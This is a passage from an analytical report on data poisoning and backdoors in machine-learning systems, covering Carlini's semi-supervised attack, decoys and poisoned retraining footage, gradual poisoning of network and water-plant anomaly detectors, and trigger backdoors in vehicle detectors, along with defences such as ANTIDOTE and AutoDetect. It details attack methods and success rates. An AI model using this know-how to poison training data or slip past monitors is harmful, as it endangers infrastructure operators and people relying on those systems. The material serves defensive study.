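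In Carlini's attack, the attacker wants the trained model to give one particular image a particular wrong label. The attacker knows the type of network, the training method and some of the labelled examples, and may add images that make up less than 1% of the unlabelled data. To make the model label a certain dog a bird, the attacker picks a correctly labelled image of a bird and adds a series of unlabelled images that change gradually from that bird into the dog. The model learns from the labelled image, labels the most similar image in the series "bird", and trains on that label. This repeats with each next image until the model labels the dog a bird.

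The attack succeeded 67% of the time when the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs, 0.1% is about 50 images. Earlier clean-label attacks on fully labelled data had needed about 1%. Carlini made only eight attempts at each setting because training was slow. In a larger run of 1,600 models with shortened training, the attack succeeded 51% of the time.

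The poisoned models were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary test images. The three most accurate training methods were the easiest to poison, while attacks rarely worked on four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini suggests that the more accurate methods learn more from the unlabelled data, including anything an attacker has added.

More human labels reduced the attack's success against one training method but not another. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of labelled images from 40 to 4,000 cut successful attacks on the first method from five out of eight to one out of eight. Against FixMatch, the attack succeeded seven times out of eight with either number of labels.

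Two variations matter more for retraining in the field. In the first, the attacker knew none of the training examples. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about half the attacks succeeded, and the rest made the model mislabel the target, but not in the way the attacker wanted. In the second, Carlini trained a model on half the unlabelled data, showed the attacker its parameters, and resumed training on the other half with 0.1% poison added. This closely resembles updating a model in service, and the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may obtain the model's parameters, unless the drone encrypts or erases them.

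Decoys are a poor substitute for Carlini's images in other ways. The basic attack blends two pictures digitally, which can't be done with physical objects. A version with more natural-looking intermediate images succeeded in nine trials out of ten at 1%, which suggests that blending is not essential. An army could try a physical equivalent, with a row of vehicles that changed step by step from a launcher into a lorry, but it would not control which frames the other side kept. Carlini's attacker also changed the label of only one exact image, and hiding a type of vehicle from every angle and in all weathers would be harder.

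Carlini also found a defence. During training, poisoned images mostly influence each other's guessed labels, while many different images influence the label of an ordinary one. A program that tracked these influences separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly in every test where the attack had worked. The defence requires training twice, once to find the poisoned images and once without them. The clean images that the program came closest to flagging were near-duplicates of one another. Drone footage could therefore cause false alarms, because successive frames are nearly identical, and a developer would probably have to remove some frames first. Carlini expected later attacks to defeat the defence.

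Later work moved from single images to backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, planted backdoors through unlabelled images by influencing the pseudo-labels the model would guess. *The Perils of Learning from Unlabeled Data* showed that an attacker could do this without knowing anything about how the victim trained the model. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025), which proposes a defence for semi-supervised learning, cites a finding that defences designed for fully labelled training become ineffective or difficult to apply in this setting. One reason is that some of them need more trusted labelled examples than a semi-supervised project has.

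The problem also affects models that learn general visual features from unlabelled images before they are trained for a specific task. According to the review of earlier work in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), poisoning a small part of that data can plant a backdoor that carries over to later tasks, and newer attacks also target object detection. If a developer adds human labels only at the last stage, the model may therefore still contain a backdoor from the unlabelled footage.

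### When the model learns to ignore decoys

Developers can collect pictures of decoys, label them correctly and train the model to disregard them, but the enemy can then make real vehicles look like decoys.

For example, analysts might notice that every plywood launcher in their footage has flat wooden wheels. They label the frames "decoy", and the next model learns to use the wheels to tell real launchers from fake ones. It passes its test because every launcher with wooden wheels in the test data is also a decoy. The enemy then fits wooden covers over the wheels of its real launchers, and the model classifies them as decoys. *AutoDetect* points out that testing would reveal a model that failed on an entire class, but this model fails only on real launchers with wooden wheel covers, which did not exist when the testers assembled their data.

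Every label in this example is correct, so this is clean-label poisoning if the enemy planned the covers when it built the decoys, and evasion if it thought of them afterwards. The launchers would be just as hard to find in either case. (The wheels also resemble a backdoor's trigger, though here the model learned the rule from honest labels.)

*Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) analyses a similar problem in cybersecurity, where a defender hides fake passwords among real ones to catch intruders. When intruders can easily check whether a password is genuine, the defender may do better to concentrate the fakes where they discourage attacks altogether. This is economic theory about passwords, and vehicles differ in many ways, but it suggests why an army might keep building decoys that the enemy can recognise, because they can still protect the real vehicles they resemble.

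Whether a model should ignore decoys at all depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Maurin gives the price of Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone as $2,500, about a quarter of the upper price of a Russian decoy. At that price, the defender can afford to shoot down every Gerbera, while ignoring one armed Shahed that resembles a Gerbera could mean losing a power station, so a model that treats both as armed is the safer choice. With interceptor missiles at a million dollars each, the defender may have to let some apparent decoys through and accept the risk that one is armed.

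Where a force does need to tell decoys from real launchers, it should prefer features that are hard to add to a decoy and hard to remove from a real launcher in use, such as engine heat, tracks in mud and movement over several days. Wooden wheels are a poor choice because the enemy can add them to a real launcher in an afternoon.

### Arguments for deliberate poisoning

Decoys can poison a model without anyone intending it. Some writers argue that states should poison models deliberately, or expect others to. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should use covert action to poison the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia. Under US law, covert action requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. The poisoning could begin in peacetime, before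 the models reach a battlefield.

Conti thinks the surest way to poison an adversary's AI is to compromise an engineer who works on it, although this is also the most difficult and the riskiest. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since an insider has access to the data store. The article treats decoys only as a supplement, to be paired with corrupted reconnaissance data, but they deserve more attention when developers keep retraining models on field recordings. Decoys put no agent at risk, and an army at war needs no cover story for using them, but they are imprecise.

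Precision matters for Conti's legal argument. Conti accepts that a poisoned model could misidentify a target and cause destruction, and says planners should limit the effect to clearly defined military situations. An insider who plants a backdoor might be able to do this, but an army that relies on decoys cannot, because it does not know which models will train on the footage or what else they will learn from it. If a poisoned model attacks a timber trailer, the people in the cab may well be civilians.

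Conti also expects retaliation, and considers the United States particularly exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Poisoning might not take a system out of service, since an adversary may keep using a degraded one if it still causes enough destruction. Conti withdraws the claim that corrupted data will "ensure misidentification", and says instead that it may make misidentification more likely.

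*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also calls insiders "uniquely dangerous". It distinguishes employees with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who plant subtle faults meant to last. Its passage on placing agents in foreign laboratories cites Conti's article, so the memorandum is not fully independent support for Conti.

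The memorandum is more useful on why poisoning could go unnoticed. Satellite operators often can't easily check a model's reports against what is on the ground, so a poisoned classifier might run undetected for months. In logistics and maintenance, the errors would look like ordinary drift. Hershkovitz concludes that system owners should assume some poisoning will occur and plan to operate under uncertainty. This is sensible even if attacks prove rare, because accidental mislabelling of decoys calls for much the same preparation.

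In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) treat corrupting data as a possible military strategy in its own right. They connect it to the spread of AI analysis of large amounts of data, citing the American use of Maven in the Iran war and similar systems in Russia, China and Israel.

None of these arguments rests on a confirmed case of someone poisoning a military retraining set. Conti offers no example and compares the idea with cryptographic sabotage in the Second World War. Hershkovitz writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four real-world cases, but none is military. Two are the Tay chatbot and a Russian-linked network that seeds online material. The other two are demonstrations by researchers, one involving manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection and the other doctored data on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The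 incidents that Vassilev and colleagues document for NIST are also civilian.

The lack of a confirmed military case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Both the victim and the attacker would want to keep such an attack secret. Confirming one would also require evidence of what the enemy intended, such as a captured order or a defector's account, because a decoy built only to draw fire leaves the same mislabelled frames in an archive as one built to corrupt training data.

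## Poisoning network and industrial monitors that are regularly retrained

A decoy corrupts a training set only if a person or a model mislabels it. An attacker can poison monitors for computer networks and machinery without any mislabelling, because these monitors train on unlabelled recordings of their own network or plant. Such anomaly detectors learn normal behaviour and raise an alarm when new measurements differ too much from it. Measurements that raised no alarm count as normal at the next retraining, so an attacker who stays just below the alarm threshold can get data into the training set.

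Researchers have tested this kind of poisoning on two kinds of civilian systems. A team from Berkeley and Intel poisoned a monitor of internet backbone traffic fairly easily. In 2020, two researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that neural-network monitors of a water plant were hard to poison. But two years later, with more colleagues and more data, they got many attacks to work.

### A backbone monitor retrained every week

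*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) uses traffic records from Abilene, an American research network that connected 12 hubs. The records give the average volume of traffic on 54 links for each five-minute interval, or 2,016 sets of measurements a week.

Traffic from one hub to another, called a flow, usually crosses several links, so the volumes on those links rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds the patterns of joint movement that account for most of the variation. On Abilene, four patterns were enough to do this. The detector approximates each new set of measurements using those four patterns and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, normally leaves a large remainder because it raises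 the volume on a few links in a way that the usual patterns don't account for.

The attacker in the study wants to send such a flood across the network undetected. In the week before, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route and varies the amount sharply. PCA finds the patterns that account for the most variation in traffic, so enough chaff shifts one of the four patterns towards the traffic on that route. When the flood arrives the following week, much of it fits a pattern that the retrained detector treats as normal.

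Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of adding chaff. The first switched a fixed amount on and off at random. The second added more whenever the link at the entry hub was already busy. The second method worked better, but it requires the attacker to know something about current traffic.

When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that raised average traffic on the route's links by 4% doubled the miss rate to 8%, and a rise of about 10% increased it to 24%. Using more than four patterns did not help.

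According to *Antidote*, a follow-up paper by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), the attacker needs only to control some customers' computers at the entry hub or compromise a router there. The attacker does not delay or delete anyone else's traffic or falsify the measurements. An attacker who controls only customers' computers has scene access, because the chaff is real traffic that the network records accurately.

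Some of the weakness is specific to this detector. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found PCA difficult to tune for practical use on Abilene and a second backbone, Geant. According to the 2009 paper, they also showed that traffic rerouted after an outage can distort the detector's description of normal traffic, with no attacker involved. The poisoning experiments added chaff to recorded data rather than to a live network, where an engineer might have asked about it.

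### Poisoning a little more each week

An engineer might well notice traffic on one route jump by 10% in a week, so Rubinstein and colleagues also tested a gradual version of the attack. They named it "boiling frog" after the folktale that a frog will not jump out of water that heats up slowly.

Weekly retraining makes this possible. Before each retraining, the operators remove measurements that the detector has flagged. In the first week, the attacker adds so little chaff that most of it escapes flagging and enters the training data. The retrained detector tolerates slightly more chaff, so the attacker can add slightly more the next week. Removing flagged data is a sensible precaution against sudden poisoning, but it is less effective against this gradual increase.

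Three weeks of growth at 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. That growth compounds to about 16%, which an operator could easily mistake for rising demand. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, another paper on the same method, the gradual version needs significantly less chaff and takes only moderately longer.

Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), compared growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. The two faster schedules significantly raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. The two slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were stealthier. An intelligence service preparing for a war that may be years away would have time to use a slower schedule.

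Gradual poisoning can also work on data other than network traffic. Britain and Ukraine, for example, are testing a buried-cable sensor for guarding military bases. If the software in a sensor like this relearned normal ground vibration from its own recordings every week, an attacker could walk a dog past the fence every evening, a few metres closer each time, until footsteps at the fence no longer raised an alarm.

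### ANTIDOTE

The defence that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed in 2009 keeps the design of the detector and replaces its statistics. They call it ANTIDOTE.

PCA measures variation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring gives enormous weight to extreme values, such as those the attacker's chaff produces. ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, which instead measures variation by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median. For example, the readings 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If the last reading changes from 14 to 100, the variance rises to about 1,254, but the median absolute deviation is still 1.

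Changing how the patterns are found meant that the alarm threshold had to change too. The old threshold was calculated as if the leftover errors followed a bell curve. PCA-GRID produces more large errors than a bell curve predicts, and Nelson found that the old threshold would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE sets its threshold from a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large errors.

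On clean data the two detectors performed about equally well, so using ANTIDOTE sacrifices little performance when nobody is attacking. With 10% chaff, the original detector's balance between missed attacks and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's hardly changed. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the poisoned training data. Rubinstein and colleagues report in the 2009 paper that moderate amounts of chaff pushed the original detector's performance towards random guessing.

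The protection covered nearly all of Abilene's 144 flows, one from each of the 12 hubs to every hub, including itself. In the original detector, attacks were consistently easiest to hide in the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles. ANTIDOTE's method removed that weak spot, but both detectors had a moderate one for traffic entering and leaving at Washington. A good average across all flows is less reassuring because an attacker who knows the network would choose a weakly protected route.

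A median ignores extreme values only while they are a minority. If four of the five readings in the example were poisoned, the median would be a poisoned value. ANTIDOTE therefore suits networks where honest traffic dominates most five-minute intervals. That is a reasonable expectation for a backbone, but less reasonable for a sensor that mostly observes the enemy.

### How far the accepted region can drift

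Abilene's detector is too complicated for a simple formula that gives the amount of poison an attacker needs. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) derives such formulas for a simpler detector, which engineers have used to detect network intrusions and monitor vibration in jet engines. This detector represents each observation as a point, takes the average of all its training points as a centre, and accepts any new point within a fixed distance r of that centre. Only accepted points are used in later training.

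Suppose the adversary wants to hide an attack that lies 2r from the original centre. The centre has to move by r before the detector will accept the attack. The adversary's best strategy is to place each poison point on the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the planned attack. The detector accepts the point, and the centre shifts slightly towards it. The edge moves with the centre, so the next poison point can go slightly further out.

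Take a detector that starts with n = 1,000 clean points. If it keeps all its data, the first poison point is one of 1,001 and moves the centre by r/1,001. The second moves it by r/1,002, and so on, so each does a little less than the one before. After i poison points, the total is

shift = r/1,001 + r/1,002 + … + r/(1,000 + i) ≈ r ln(1 + i/n)

For a shift of r, the logarithm has to equal 1, so i = 1,000 × (e − 1), or about 1,718 accepted poison points.

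Now suppose the detector keeps exactly 1,000 points and each new point displaces an average old one. Every poison point then moves the centre by the full r/1,000, however many came before it:

shift = r i/n

Under the linear formula, a shift of r takes 1,000 points. Kloft and Laskov prove both this formula and the logarithmic one. The logarithmic formula gives an upper limit on the shift, so 1,718 is roughly the minimum number of points needed, while the linear formula gives the exact shift for an adversary using the best strategy.

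The gap between 1,718 and 1,000 looks modest, but it widens quickly when the planned attack is further from normal.

| Distance the centre must move | Poison points if all data are kept | Poison points if each displaces an average old point |
|---|---|---|
| r | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | about 19,086 | 3,000 |

Keeping all the old data therefore defends against poisoning, but it also slows the detector's adjustment to legitimate change, which is the purpose of retraining. For this reason, Kloft and Laskov call their result for keeping all the data "not quite useful".

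Changing the rule for discarding old points does little to slow the adversary. Discarding a random point gives the adversary the same progress on average, and discarding the oldest gives a similar result. Discarding the old point most similar to the new one still allowed linear progress in simulations with 100 training points, although Kloft and Laskov had expected this rule to be more secure because it keeps the collection varied. When each point had many dimensions, the rule was even less secure than discarding an average point.

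### When the attacker supplies only some of the data

The figures in the table assume that every new point comes from the adversary. In practice honest points arrive too, and they pull the centre back. The further it has moved, the harder they pull. If the adversary supplies a share ν of the new points, its push is proportional to ν × r and the honest pull is proportional to (1 − ν) × shift. These balance when

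shift = r × ν / (1 − ν)

With a 5% share, the centre never gets further than about 0.053r on average, even if the adversary continues for years. Kloft and Laskov simulated half a million steps, and the results closely matched the formula.

This result depends on the detector accepting every honest point, and that becomes less likely as the centre moves. Honest points on the far side start to fall outside the accepted region, the detector rejects them, and the adversary's share of the accepted data rises. The drift then speeds up. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to cap false alarms. If the share of honest points that the detector rejects exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier safe version and the attack has failed. With that rule, the average shift can never exceed

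r × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The next table applies this formula with false alarms capped at 1%.

| Adversary's share of new data | Limit if the detector accepts all honest data | Limit with false alarms capped at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053r | 0.063r |
| 20% | 0.25r | 0.26r |
| 50% | 1.00r | 1.02r |
| 80% | 4.00r | 4.05r |

The limit does not depend on n or on how long the attack lasts. To move the centre by r, the adversary has to supply about half of the new data. That would be hard to arrange and hide on a busy network. But the enemy may cause more than half of what a quiet sensor facing its positions records, in which case the formula offers hardly any protection.

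The cap also works only if someone counts false alarms on data known to be clean. An operator who counts all alarms cannot tell whether a rise comes from drift in the detector or from more intruders. One solution is to keep a protected set of clean measurements and run every retrained detector on it.

Two of the model's assumptions matter in practice. First, the proof for capped false alarms requires honest data to be spread evenly on both sides of the centre along the direction of the attack. Real data may not be, although Kloft and Laskov report that their limits held up well on real web traffic. Second, the distance r has to stay fixed. They warn that if a detector also relearned its own threshold, an adversary could poison that too.

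### Faked sensors in a water plant

An industrial control system runs a physical process such as water treatment. Sensors report levels, flows and pressures to a small computer called the controller, which opens valves and starts pumps. A separate anomaly detector receives the same readings and looks for combinations that the plant does not normally produce.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) considers an attacker who has taken over a sensor or its connection. For example, the attacker could report a low water level when a tank is full, so that the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector would normally catch this, so the attacker first sends milder false readings, and the detector retrains on any that raise no alarm. The paper assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains, but cannot send different readings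 to the controller and the detector.

The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short run of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. The rebuilt version is less accurate when the readings are unlike those in its training data, and a large enough error raises an alarm. Abilene's detector works on the same principle, but a neural network can capture more complicated relationships than PCA's straight-line patterns.

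Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two poisoning programs. The simpler one, interpolation, moves in steps from normal readings towards the planned attack and takes a smaller step whenever the detector raises an alarm. The other, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the training process to estimate which false readings would do most to hide the attack. It is far slower, taking 67 seconds per round in one test, compared with just over a second for interpolation.

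Kravchik and Shabtai tested both on data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The data cover 51 sensors and switches, with readings taken every second over seven normal days and four days that include 36 staged attacks. They chose ten attacks that involved faked sensor readings.

Poisoning could not hide any of the ten attacks at full size. Most set a sensor far beyond the highest value in the training data. Kravchik and Shabtai then scaled the attacks down and got four of them past the detector. One of the four needed no poison, because scaling it down had already put it below the alarm threshold. Halving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped it. The other three took only one or two poison samples, but adding two related sensors to the detector's inputs blocked all three.

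Tests on artificial wave-shaped signals were also encouraging for the defender. In one set-up, hiding an attack of moderate size took more poison samples than there were clean training samples. The number of poison samples needed grew roughly in proportion to the amount of clean data. Kravchik and Shabtai kept the SWaT training set short to save computing time, so an attacker would have needed more poison samples against a full-sized one.

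They conclude that detectors based on a plant's physics "cannot easily be manipulated", for two reasons. First, physical laws tie the readings together, so a false level reading has to agree with flows and pumps that the attacker does not control. Second, the network was small, so it was hard to change its response to the attack without also causing errors on normal data.

### More attacks succeed in the extended study

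The later study is less reassuring. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, used the same two programs on more data. (Kravchik was by then also affiliated with Rafael, an Israeli arms manufacturer, but all the systems in the study are civilian.)

The SWaT tests covered seven attacks, each with control of a single sensor, against detectors that monitored three or four signals. Interpolation hid all seven attacks when the detector examined two readings at a time, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30. The number of poison samples ranged from one to 39, each a stretch of false readings long enough to follow the signal's natural cycle.

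They found similar results on BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network, and WADI, a small-scale physical one. For each attack they chose on these networks, at least one of the two programs found poison that worked at every reading length they tried.

Changes in the tests probably explain why so many more attacks worked in 2022. The recordings of SWaT's staged attacks include the faked readings but not the true ones, so in 2020 the researchers had to build their poison without knowing the real state of the plant. In 2022 they applied the same manipulations to normal recordings, so their simulated attacker knew the true readings, as a real attacker would. The 2022 attacks were also less extreme. No false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the sensor's normal range, while in the 2020 tests one sensor's reading deviated from normal by more than 22 times that width.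 The earlier finding of robustness is therefore most reliable for crude attacks, which a careful attacker would avoid.

Recorded data cannot show how a plant reacts to false readings, so Kravchik and colleagues used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 automatic controllers. They designed four attacks, each of which fakes one sensor's readings for two or three hours and forces the plant to shut down. Poisoning worked in all four cases.

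| What the faked sensor reports | Poison samples | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much of an ingredient flowing in | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Too much liquid leaving the separator | 5 | 349 | 7 |
| Too little liquid leaving the separator | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| A fixed value for liquid leaving the separator | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The seven remaining alarms came right before the shutdown, after the faking had ended, and gave operators no useful warning.

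The attack was harder to carry out than the small number of poison samples suggests. The controllers reacted to every false reading, which disturbed other signals and could set off the detector. Poison could also shut the plant down too early and reveal the attacker. Timing mattered too, because an attack that worked at one moment could fail a little later. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict shutdowns. They injected poison only when a shutdown was unlikely, and launched the attack only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was above 80%. Training these models took hundreds to thousands of simulated runs for each attack. A real attacker would need an accurate simulator of the target plant or a long time inside the plant itself.

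The attacker's knowledge of the detector also matters. On artificial signals, poison designed for an autoencoder failed every time against a different type of neural network, though it reduced that network's errors on the attack by a similar amount. With a longer campaign, the attack might have gone undetected. Kravchik and colleagues argue that it is fair to assume the attacker has full knowledge, because states are often behind attacks on industrial systems. A military user should probably assume the same.

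### Making the industrial detector harder to poison

The extended study tested three defences that need few resources. Lowering the alarm threshold forced the attacker to use more poison and made some attacks impossible. On SWaT the threshold could go from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the original setting had made poisoning easier without preventing any false alarms. That will not be true of every plant, and a threshold set too low will flood operators with false alarms.

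Examining longer runs of readings also helped, and it reduced the detector's performance only slightly. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with runs of 40.

The third defence runs two detectors side by side, one on short runs and one on long runs, and raises an alarm if either flags the data. On artificial signals, poisoning the short-run detector alone took eight samples, poisoning the long-run detector alone took five, and poisoning both together took 62. For a slightly smaller attack, the figures were five, three and 12. The two detectors also filter the data used to retrain them, so poison has to pass both before it can affect either. The models trained on Ukraine's archive lack this protection, so two detectors there can agree because the same bad frames misled both.

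### Why the backbone was easier to poison than the plants

The two sets of figures measure different things. Rubinstein and colleagues measured the share of attacks that got through undetected, and an attacker who can repeat a flood may be satisfied with 24% or 50%. Kravchik and colleagues counted poisoning as a success only if it hid one chosen attack and caused no false alarms on normal data. The backbone attack would look weaker under this stricter standard, and the plants would look more vulnerable if success were counted as Rubinstein and colleagues did.

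Some of the difference is real, however. Extra traffic on a backbone produces accurate, consistent measurements on every link along its route, while a faked water level contradicts the reading from the flow meter next to it unless the attacker fakes that too. This explains why two extra sensors were enough to block three attacks in 2020. But a few extra sensors won't always be enough, since the 2022 attacks succeeded against detectors with three or four related signals.

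In a plant, the controller also acts on the false readings, so each round of poisoning risks an early shutdown or a visible fault. Chaff traffic on a backbone network has no comparable effect, because a well-run network has enough spare capacity to carry it.

How easily a monitor can be poisoned also depends on the statistics it uses. PCA models the directions in which the data vary most, and an attacker can add variation at will. ANTIDOTE, which uses different statistics, resisted the same chaff on the same network. An operator whose monitor is easy to poison may therefore be able to fix it by changing the statistics, without giving up regular retraining.

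For armed forces, the most important difference between these monitors is probably how easily an enemy can reach them. To poison the monitor of a warship's engine, an enemy would have to reach a sensor or its wiring, and would need a good model of the engine to avoid causing a fault too soon. To poison the monitor of a network that accepts outside traffic, or of a fence beside a public road, an enemy only has to send traffic or approach the fence regularly. These more exposed monitors should be the first to get robust statistics and a cap on false alarms.

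## Hidden triggers in images of vehicles and people

A poisoned monitor misses one kind of attack whenever it occurs. A backdoor in a vehicle detector gives the attacker more control, because the attacker decides when to show the trigger. Researchers have planted such backdoors many times using civilian images, but TNO was much less successful with images of military vehicles.

### TNO's experiment on military vehicles

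*AutoDetect* describes tests on a military-style dataset, not on a fielded system. The researchers found no large public collection of military images, so they built a small one, MilCivVeh, from online pictures. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Most of the pictures show fairly large vehicles from ground level, unlike images from a reconnaissance drone, which show small vehicles from above.

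An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and assigns the object to a class. TNO adapted BadDet, an attack published in 2022, to plant a backdoor in an object detector. The researchers blended a small colourful square into the top-left corner of some training images and changed their labels to "military truck". The attacker wants the trained detector to classify any vehicle as a military truck when the square is present. This is dirty-label poisoning, and it requires access to the stored data.

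The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, the older YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned images. They tried squares from 10 to 50 pixels wide. They measured the F1 score on clean test images, given here as a percentage, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, lowest to highest | F1 on clean images where the attack did best |
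|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3% to 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0% to 52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2% to 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3% to 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1% to 49.5% | 69.1 |

The attack worked about half the time at best, and only when the attacker had corrupted 40% of the images. At that level, the F1 score fell by more than 20 points, which a test on correctly labelled images would reveal. BadDet did better on civilian photographs. It reported success rates against YOLOv3 of 48.5% on the standard dataset MS COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007, another standard dataset, at a 30% poisoning rate.

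### Errors on images without the square

The square probably had even less effect than these modest success rates suggest. The poisoned detectors also misclassified many vehicles as trucks in clean images, often at a similar or higher rate than in images with the square. TNO's researchers suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors. If 30% of the training images have false labels, a detector is trained on so many tanks labelled "truck" that it starts to confuse the two classes, with or without the square.

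If a poisoned detector mislabels 25 of 100 other vehicles as trucks without the square and 28 with it, the attack success rate is 28%. But the square accounts for only three of those errors, and the attacker can't control the other 25.

The size of the square also made no consistent difference. YOLOv10's highest success rate at 30% poisoning came with the smallest square, which covered about 0.1% of the image, although a working trigger should succeed more often when it is easier to see. The researchers added the runs at 20% poisoning to help separate the effect of the square from that of the false labels, and success in those runs fell to 10% or less.

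*AutoDetect* still treats backdoors as a threat to military detectors. It warns that stealthier methods from image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole image, could one day work on detectors too. This worry is reasonable, but the experiment mainly shows that a large number of false labels makes a detector worse.

### AutoDetect's results and their limits

The study also introduces AutoDetect, a tool for finding patched images before training. Like the water-plant detectors, it is an autoencoder, but it was trained on ordinary photographs instead of sensor readings. It compares each image with its rebuilt version, averages the error over areas 25 pixels wide, and flags the image if the highest average is much higher than usual.

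TNO reports the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patched image gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images, 0.965 on MS COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007. PAD, an existing patch-finding method, scored 0.902 on the military images but only 0.633 on MS COCO, and needed far more computing time.

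The tool's practical advantage for armed forces is that its autoencoder needs no military training images. It does need a few clean images to establish what a normal error looks like. The researchers used 99 for MilCivVeh, few enough for a person to check by hand.

The test was easier than real use in several ways. Every test image appeared twice, once clean and once patched, so half the images were poisoned, and AUROC does not measure how many false alarms a user would face when poison is rare. The researchers also added all the squares digitally. A painted panel on a dirty vehicle, photographed at an angle, may be harder to detect. Real vehicles also carry numbers and recognition symbols, some of which might cause false alarms.

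AutoDetect was weakest against small squares. On MS COCO, its score fell from 0.965 for squares 25 pixels wide to 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503 for 10, which is almost guessing. The researchers doubt that such small squares can poison a model enough to matter, but their highest success rate at 30% poisoning came with a 10-pixel square, so it seems too early to dismiss small squares. The researchers also did not retrain a detector without the flagged images, which would have shown how much AutoDetect protects it.

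### Two boxes around one object

Backdoors in object detectors are less reliable than many published success rates suggest, according to *BadDet+*, a civilian study by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026). A detector can draw two boxes around one object and give them different classes. The usual measure counts an attack as successful if one box has the attacker's class, even if the other has the right one.

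Dunnett and colleagues ran BadDet with the trigger on the object itself instead of in the corner of the image. On MS COCO, three detectors reported the attacker's class for over 99% of triggered objects, but also reported the true class for between 45% and 76% of them. On photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger, one detector reported the wrong class for 94% of the signs and the right class for 99%, so most signs got both labels. An operator would see both, but a drone that picks its own targets would act on whichever label its software selected.

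The result depended heavily on the detector. YOLOv5, which is related to the two detectors TNO tested, assigned the wrong class to 82% of the same physical signs and the right class to 22%. Results varied even more for attacks meant to hide objects from the detector. With poisoned data alone, these attacks hid between less than 1% and about 72% of the physical signs, depending on the method and the detector.

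Poisoning more images did not reliably make the attack succeed, and two of the detectors still reported some true classes at the maximum poisoning rate. Dunnett and colleagues therefore designed a stronger attack, which penalises the detector during training for recognising a triggered object. It worked much better in most tests, but it requires the attacker to control the training program as well as the data. A dishonest contractor might have that control, but an army that can only arrange what a drone films would not.

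### Everyday objects as triggers

An army with only scene access also can't paste squares into finished images, so it has to use a real object and hope that the other side records it. Most of the early evidence on real objects comes from images of faces. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects: coloured stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They chose an object, changed the label on photographs showing it to one volunteer's name, and mixed these with clean photographs for training.

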